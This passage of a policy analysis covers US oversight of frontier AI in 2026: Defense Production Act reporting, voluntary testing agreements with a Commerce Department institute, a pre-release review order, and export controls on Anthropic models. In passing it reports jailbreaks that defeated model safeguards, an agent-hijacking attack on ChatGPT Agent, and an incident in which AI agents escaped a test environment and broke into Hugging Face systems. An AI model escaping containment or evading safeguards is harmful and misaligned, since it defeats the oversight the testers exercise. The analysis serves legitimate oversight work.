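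The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would keep the power to collect information but narrow it by striking the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from Section 705. The government could then collect only information "necessary" to enforcing or administering the DPA or, for industry studies, information that is "essential". Courts sometimes read "necessary" loosely, but a judge would see that Congress had deliberately removed the looser word, "appropriate". An official could no longer justify a question about AI safety just by showing that the answer would be useful.

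Other changes are smaller. The maximum fines for refusing to provide information and for officials who disclose confidential answers would both rise tenfold, to $100,000. The government could not use the section to collect sensitive personal information, which might affect questions about employees with access to a model's weights. Anyone challenging an action under the DPA would have to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *Reich*.

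The bill would also apply the ordinary federal public comment procedure to DPA rules. Those rules are now subject only to the DPA's own 30-day comment requirement. The bill would keep that requirement and its exception for urgent temporary rules.

The bill would help the official in two ways. It would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the case for asking about biological risks. It would also create a government subcommittee on emerging technology and direct it to consider AI. The subcommittee could not demand reports from developers, but its existence would support the argument that AI belongs within the DPA.

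### What a new order would need

To bring back continuing reports, the official would have to get through six steps.

1. Make sure that Section 705 is in force. If Congress misses the December 11 deadline, the order would depend on the disputed two-year period.

2. Give a defense purpose for every question. The order should name Section 705 and identify specific threats, such as the theft of weights by a foreign government. A judge could reject questions that serve only a general interest in safe or ethical AI.

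3. Assign the work to an official who has the necessary powers. The President can change DPA delegations by executive order and did so for energy in September 2026, as *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) recounts. Relying on the 2012 delegation would leave room for a dispute over subpoenas, so a new order should grant Commerce that power expressly.

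4. Show that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. This may be harder than in 2023, because developers now give some information to federal testers and state governments. If Commerce ignored those sources, a company could challenge the request as unnecessary.

5. Choose between a survey and a rule. A survey needs no new executive order but cannot supply continuing reports. A rule can, though it gives opponents a text to challenge before anyone has filed a report. The rule should also require test results before a model's launch, which the 2024 proposal did not guarantee. If it made the launch wait for official approval, however, the objection that the DPA does not authorize restrictions would become much stronger.

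6. Be ready to enforce the first refusal. Once Commerce took a subpoena to court, the company could raise every objection to the program. If the government lost on a broad reading of the law, the ruling could also endanger the surveys that BIS conducts in other industries.

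## Obtaining early access through agreements with the Commerce Department's AI institute

Section 705 does little to help officials test a model before launch. The government's known tests of unreleased models have depended on the developers' consent, usually through an agreement with a small institute in the Commerce Department.

The Biden administration set up the institute as the US AI Safety Institute after Executive Order 14110. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

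### What the institute can sign

The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its listed tasks do not include inspections, fines or licensing.

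NIST's statute lets it enter into research contracts. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act also lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. Under these agreements, the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay its partner.

The institute has had an agreement of this kind since February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The agreement's first product was DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, chemistry. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that the models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The partners have kept the questions out of circulation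 because models can learn a widely distributed test and then score well without being safer.

The institute has used memoranda of understanding, which record what each side intends to do, to obtain access to the models themselves. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the first two as "non-legally binding". An agency can sign such a memorandum without special permission from Congress if the work falls within its mission, but it gains no right that a court would enforce.

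### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The institute announced its first agreements with model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

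That October, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, according to Pistillo and Stix. He also directed other agencies to develop classified tests. Both kinds of testing were to be voluntary, so developers could refuse.

NIST presented the 2024 agreements as building on Executive Order 14110, but they outlasted President Trump's revocation of the order because they rested on the companies' consent.

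When the institute was renamed in 2025, it was also given a new mission, under which it was to be industry's primary point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy. The current version of its mission also includes comparing American models with those of adversaries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks give the institute reasons to stay on good terms with developers, which helps it get access but could make it slower to criticize them.

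On May 5, 2026, the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit its new directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This brought the number of developers with announced agreements to five, not including Meta.

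The 2026 announcement emphasized national security more than the 2024 one did. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none.

### Public and private terms

NIST made these terms public through press releases, which do not include the agreements themselves. The releases leave out much that would matter to Kestrel's developer and to an official planning a test:

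- which new models count as "major";
- how much notice the institute gets, and how long it may test;
- whether testers can see anything beyond the model's answers;
- who may publish the findings, and whether the developer can remove passages;
- how either side can end the agreement.

Confidentiality is clearer, because general law protects a developer regardless of the terms of its memorandum. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records but exempts confidential business information. A cooperative research agreement can also keep some results of the joint work secret for up to five years.

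### What the tests have found

The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to a NIST announcement. The announcement did not identify the models or give any results, so the figure is evidence that developers cooperate, but not that the tests have any effect.

The best public example of a test before release is still the American and British institutes' joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They used questions, practical tasks and attempts to get around the safeguards, none of which requires access to the model's internals. When the American testers tried publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts written to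 defeat a model's safeguards, most of them worked. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited.

Anthropic released the model on October 22, four weeks before the report came out, so customers could not use the findings to decide whether to adopt it at launch. The published terms of Anthropic's agreement also did not make the launch depend on the results.

The institute's early access to ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, had a clearer effect. The product can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI later reported that the institute's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had an obvious interest in doing so, since the flaws put its own customers at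 risk.

The institute does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. It has assessed Chinese models this way, including GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. These assessments show what the institute can do once it has a model, but they come after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

### Choosing the terms of a test

An official negotiating over Kestrel would have to settle what testers can see, how long they have and whether the safeguards are on.

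The simplest form of access, called black-box access, is to send questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access also includes the calculations inside the model, and sometimes the weights.

| Access | What testers see | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers only | Measuring what a user could achieve; attacking the safeguards |
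| Grey-box | Answers and some internal figures | Measuring how confident the model is in an answer |
| White-box | Internal calculations, sometimes weights | Looking for deception, hidden goals or a substituted model |

Developers resist deeper access because it can expose trade secrets, and it is not always useful enough to justify a dispute. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how far they could see into a model. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. When auditors tried to detect lies by four open-weight language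 models, most of the benefit of deeper access came from the first step into the models' internal calculations.

These results are a rough guide, because the first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and none of the three measured dangerous abilities such as designing a weapon. But they suggest that if Kestrel's developer refuses white-box access, the official can bargain for more queries and computing time instead, and insist on white-box access only where the purpose is to detect deception or substitution.

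The time needed depends on how rare the behavior is. Suppose that Kestrel, working as an agent, tries to break out of its test environment once in every 1,000 tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once is:

100 tasks: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 percent

3,000 tasks: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If each task takes an hour and the testers can run 20 at once, 3,000 tasks take 150 hours, or just over six days nonstop. The testers would then need time to study and report their findings and check any fixes. A few days may be enough for a set of written questions, but a serious test of an agent needs weeks.

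Testing Kestrel with its safeguards off shows what the model can do if someone later steals the weights or finds a jailbreak, while testing it with them on shows what an ordinary customer could get from it. An official should ask for both versions, because the right response to dangerous abilities depends on how strong the safeguards are.

### How an agreement can fail

The developer may give the institute too little notice. Companies often finish a model close to its launch date, and the agreements' public terms don't guarantee a minimum notice period. Pistillo and Stix proposed that developers report early signs of a dangerous ability when their own tests first reveal them, so that officials could prepare before the finished model arrives. They also wanted institutes like this one to receive the reports and classify them if necessary.

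The tested model may be weaker than the one the developer releases. This can happen innocently, because developers keep improving a model until launch. A developer could also submit a weaker model deliberately, and testers who see only its answers would struggle to notice. The official can ask the developer to identify the exact version tested in writing and to report later changes. After launch, the institute can repeat some of its tests on the public product and look for an unexplained jump in ability.

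The developer may also limit the investigation itself. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The case shows how narrow access can become when the developer has a say in the terms, although the investigation did not take place under one of the institute's agreements.

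The government can also withhold findings. In June 2026, administration officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials about the reported order and argued that published research helps developers of models and tests to compete. In November the institute was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as instructions for an attack, but a complete halt also hides findings that would be safe to publish and leaves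 outsiders unable to judge the quality of the tests.

The institute is in a weak position, with unstable leadership and a small budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the institute into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

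Control of the institute has also been moving toward the White House. In October the administration planned to have three of the institute's senior officials report to the White House's science and cyber directors, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters think the institute could gain money and influence from being closer to the president. A developer may hesitate to hand over an unprotected model if it does not know who will control the results.

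Finally, a developer can decline to sign. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement until May 2026, almost two years after the first ones. A company that has signed can also stop cooperating, perhaps because a competitor is about to launch or because the last test went badly.

### Whether refusable access is oversight

Supporters of the agreements point out that they already work without a new statute. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) endorses a proposal that developers share models with new abilities a few weeks before release so that the government can prepare for any threat through existing channels. Loesel warns that officials with the power to block a launch could demand concessions in return for approval, beginning with cyberattack protections and ending with political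 control over what models may say. He cites China, where a requirement to register AI services grew into a licensing system.

Cooperation has another advantage that Loesel does not mention. Under unenforceable agreements, developers have given the institute unprotected models that Section 705 does not clearly require them to supply. This access is among the most useful in the field.

The argument against relying on these agreements is that a developer has the most reason to refuse a test when it is most likely to produce bad news. The institute's 40 evaluations are not evidence against this, because they include only models that developers chose to share. Even after completing a test, the institute cannot delay a launch or require a repair. The agreements are a good way to learn about models from willing companies, but they are not oversight in the way a reactor inspection is, because the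 developer can end them.

The agreements have also become less clearly voluntary. After the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic, a developer may think that refusing a test is risky, even though the institute itself cannot punish a refusal.

### Remedies if a developer refuses

If Kestrel's developer signs a memorandum and then withholds the model, the institute has no legal remedy. It cannot subpoena the model or fine the company, and a court will not enforce a promise that both sides understood to be non-binding. The review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, so it provides no remedy either.

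A binding contract would help only a little. The government could sue for breach, but it would have trouble calculating damages for a missed test, and judges are reluctant to order a company to perform a contract that depends on its continuing cooperation. Research agreements also usually let either side withdraw after giving notice. The government could at least negotiate a long notice period, so that a company planning to withdraw would have to say so before its next launch.

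Lying to the institute carries more legal risk than refusing its requests. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even if the statement was voluntary. A developer that gave the institute a weakened Kestrel and described it as the launch version could face prosecution. A written statement identifying the version would make such a case much easier to prove.

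## The 2026 framework for voluntary review before release

The Commerce Department's institute can test a model under its agreements, but it has no role in deciding who receives the model next. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a procedure that covers both testing and that decision. The procedure applies to models with strong hacking abilities, such as those Anthropic announced in April for its Mythos model.

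### How Section 3 works

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to design the procedure: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cyber defense agency. NIST, the institute's parent, had only a consulting role.

For Kestrel's developer, the procedure would have five steps:

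1. While Kestrel is still under development, the developer asks the government whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure Kestrel's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. They may share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate".
3. The director of the NSA decides whether Kestrel crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
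4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release Kestrel to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

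In the third step, the order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director just after mentioning both the threshold and the designation of a model, so the phrase could refer to either. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* and other commentary assume that the director designates individual models.

The threshold also depends only on cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition, although the institute could still test it under an agreement.

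Suppose Kestrel's developer plans to give the model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on October 20. A full 30-day review would begin on September 1. Section 3 does not regulate the 19 days between the two releases or specify what should happen if officials find a problem. Just Security points out that the partners' "early" access has no end date, so a developer and the government could agree never to release a model to the public.

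The order names no statute, which matters little if developers really can refuse, because agencies need no special power to accept access that developers offer, as the institute does. The omission would be a serious problem if officials tried to make the review compulsory. Section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one and that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

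Developers cannot enforce the order either. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights against the government, so if officials kept Kestrel for 45 days, its developer could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The government began to influence releases before the framework was ready. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, 2026, but two White House offices asked it to hold back. Neither office was among the departments leading the work under Section 3.

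OpenAI opened a limited preview that day instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

Accounts of the government's role in choosing the first customers differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received a list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers first needed government clearance. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had individually approved each of about 20 partners.

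Over the next two weeks, OpenAI negotiated with senior officials. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI then said it had received a green light from the government, and it released the model widely on July 9, 13 days later than planned.

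The request went beyond the procedure in Section 3, which covers the period before trusted partners get a model. OpenAI's trusted partners already had GPT-5.6, and officials were asking the company to withhold it from everyone else. The order does not provide for such a delay or set a limit on it.

Other developers also gave the government early access that summer. Google said on July 21 that it had let officials see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

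### A framework that only participants can read

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to the *Complaint* (2026) in the nonprofit Protect Democracy's lawsuit to obtain the documents.

The next day, officials went over the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

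Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition is broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capabilities. If the report is accurate, officials could ask for models because of biological or other dangers.

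During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it. "Employees" would have limited access, and Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the restriction would seriously hinder a company that uses its newest model in its research. It would also limit risks from a company's internal use of models before release, which most oversight proposals overlook. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant but leaves little time to fix problems.

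The framework excludes open-weight models and says nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the administration told companies it was considering adding open-weight models.

A practical reason for excluding open-weight models is that a voluntary review can do little about the leading Chinese ones, whose developers do not need the US government's goodwill, according to sources cited in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse. Some of their developers like having fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

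The framework's secrecy may discourage companies that missed the briefing from volunteering, because they do not know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that attended can plan their launches around rules that their smaller competitors have never seen.

The government has good reasons to hide the benchmark, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, but it has less reason to hide the rules of the process. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, notes that export rules for encryption long stated key lengths publicly while the government kept its own assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants the framework to list the abilities that trigger a review, let a release go ahead by default when the time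 for review runs out, and give developers written reasons and an appeal.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House shortly before the August meeting to ask how officials assess models and on what basis they had restricted Anthropic's, according to the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The senators wanted legislation to set public rules in place of changing instructions from the White House.

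### The lawsuit over the documents

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, its legal basis and the participants' names. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. The suit concerns whether the government may keep the records secret, not whether the framework is lawful.

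On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Its index of the records is nevertheless informative, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) recounts:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- Another seven-page record is a draft of an executive order on AI security from May 24. It includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government identified this as the record on the legal basis for the framework.
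- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, naming partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. ONCD had drawn the names from confidential customer lists.

The messages begin the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and continue for more than six weeks after the framework was finished. This suggests that the government cleared customers as a continuing practice, and that developers proposed the names.

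The government relies on four exemptions in the Act, and its case is stronger for some records than for others. Customer lists are a familiar kind of confidential business information. The draft order looks like internal legal advice, which the Act also protects.

The framework itself is harder to withhold. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. An agency can sometimes classify a document later, but it would have to explain why. The exemption for internal deliberations also fits poorly, because the framework is a finished document that officials went over with outside companies. The government also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it, but it is doubtful that a set of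 procedures counts as such information. A judge can read the records privately before deciding.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. There appears to have been none by December 6 either, and the framework still appears to be unpublished.

### Is the review voluntary?

The administration says developers take part by choice. Section 3(c) supports this, and the order's statement of policy promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector". Press reports cited by Just Security also suggest that companies had bargaining power. According to those reports, the government first planned a 90-day review and cut it to 30 days to reduce the industry's objections.

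The Center for American Progress argues that the administration nonetheless runs the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, with the export controls on Anthropic as the implicit threat. The Center also worries about political abuse, because no public rule would stop officials from approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the other's.

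This criticism extends beyond the president's opponents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than President Biden's policy. De Mooy thinks developers probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

Under a true licensing system, however, releasing a model without permission is illegal, but OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The Commerce Department might then have imposed export controls, but it would have had to use a separate legal power and defend that decision in court. In some respects, developers are worse off under the framework than under a licensing law, because as far as outsiders can tell they lack the published criteria, deadline and right to appeal that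 license applicants usually have.

Just Security argues instead that the companies cooperate because it benefits them. Leading developers have invested billions of dollars and want protection from competitors. A review designed with their help can make them look responsible, give their products a kind of official approval and keep Congress from writing the rules. The White House gains influence over an industry it has no statutory power to license.

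This explanation fits the August meeting better than the events of June. A company may be glad to help write the rules, but OpenAI clearly did not want to delay GPT-5.6. The evidence best supports the view that the framework is legally voluntary and that at least one developer complied under pressure. No developer is known to have refused a request under it, so the consequences of refusing are still unknown. Whether the pressure on OpenAI was illegal depends on what officials told the company in private.

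### When an official request becomes coercion

Government officials may ask a company to do something, argue for it and criticize the company in public. But the First Amendment bars them from threatening punishment to suppress speech, even without a formal order.

The Supreme Court distinguished advice from coercion in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them, and the publishers sued. The state argued that the commission, which had no power to ban books, was only giving advice. The Court looked at what the commission had done and held that it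 had created an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it. In a private meeting, she allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the lawsuit to proceed. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

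Courts consider in particular the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor decides a case.

On the public facts, OpenAI's experience would satisfy some of these better than others. The two White House offices that made the request do not license or fine AI developers. But the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic, a competitor, two weeks earlier, and its secretary took part in the talks with OpenAI. A judge could find that any developer would have considered that restriction when deciding how to respond. However, no public record shows an official mentioning a penalty, and OpenAI's chief executive described the talks as collaborative.

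A developer would also have to prove that the government suppressed speech, which may be its hardest task because both Supreme Court cases concerned books or political advocacy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas. Model weights are numbers that people cannot read the way programmers read source code, and customers of GPT-5.6 get access to a service, not the weights. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

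Even if release is protected, the purpose of the request matters. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for its views, whereas officials who ask a developer to wait while banks fix their software can point to a danger unrelated to the ideas a model expresses. A court would judge such a request more leniently than one made because the model criticized the president. The developer would have a much stronger case against a secret demand to change a model's political answers.

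The developer would then need to show that the pressure caused the delay. Altman's statement about the planned open launch would help OpenAI show this. A hospital or software company left off the partner list would have more trouble. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed claims that federal officials had pressured social media platforms to remove posts. The plaintiffs could not link specific officials' pressure to the platforms' treatment of them, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts.

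A 13-day delay would probably end before a judge ruled, and damages against federal officials for First Amendment violations are very hard to obtain. The developer would therefore ask for an order against future pressure and would have to show that more pressure was likely. Frequent model releases and a continuing framework would make that easier to show.

A developer whose release is not speech could still argue that officials acted without legal authority. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows lawsuits only over final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. The government would answer that a request has no legal consequences. The developer would have to persuade the court that the request was in practice an order, which again requires evidence of what would have happened if the developer had refused.

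For Kestrel, the difference between persuasion and coercion could depend on a few sentences in a meeting. An official who asks for two more weeks, explains the risk to power companies and confirms that refusal will bring no penalty is using persuasion. If the official adds that Anthropic also thought it had a choice, that implied threat gives the developer the beginning of a coercion case, if someone wrote it down.

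## Stopping a release with export controls

White House officials could only ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, and Anthropic took both off the market worldwide. The order was based on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive American products and know-how from hostile armies and weapons programs. The government withdrew the order before any court decided whether the law allowed it.

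### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military or similar uses. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, it has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System*. BIS carries out the 2018 act through the Export Administration Regulations.

An "item" under the Act is a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that the regulations cover every item in the United States and every American-made item abroad, with some exclusions. Companies don't always need a license to export a covered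 item. The Commerce Control List describes the more sensitive items, and all other covered items fall into a class called EAR99, which companies can usually export without a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically, as an export. It also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release is called a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country. The deemed export rule covers source code, the form of software that programmers write, but not object code, the form a computer runs.

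Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in speech or writing. Foreign persons do not include US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees. Suppose Kestrel's developer employs a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If it shows her controlled technology, it has exported that technology to France, even if the technology stays in the United States.

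BIS normally changes the rules by publishing a regulation that applies to everyone, but it can also send one company an is-informed letter requiring a license for exports that previously needed none. The letter takes effect at once, without a public draft, and the government does not usually publish it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

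Ignoring a letter is dangerous. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. If BIS counted every answer to a foreign user as a violation, 1,000 answers would expose a developer to:

1,000 × $300,000 = $300 million

A popular model can give that many answers in seconds.

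### The case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It intended Mythos 5 for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that stopped it from answering certain questions, including some on cybersecurity and biology, according to Fortune (2026).

Another company, identified in press reports as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then told the administration that it had found a jailbreak. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

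The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both versions. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No public test results show which account is correct.

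On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could apply for licenses, but under the regulation Lutnick cited, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

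The letter did not forbid sales to Americans, but an online service can't easily tell which of its users are American. It can block most users in a given country by checking where their connections come from, but a connection from Chicago could belong to a US citizen or an Indian one. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out that sorting users by citizenship requires knowing who each of them is. Anthropic did not have that information, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

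More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. On June 18 two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent him 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked about the legal basis, the evidence, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

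Meanwhile, Anthropic and the government were holding intense daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the controls in a second letter, which removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organizations "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

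Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not elaborate in the letter. He kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5, the version ordinary customers had used, remained under the original order.

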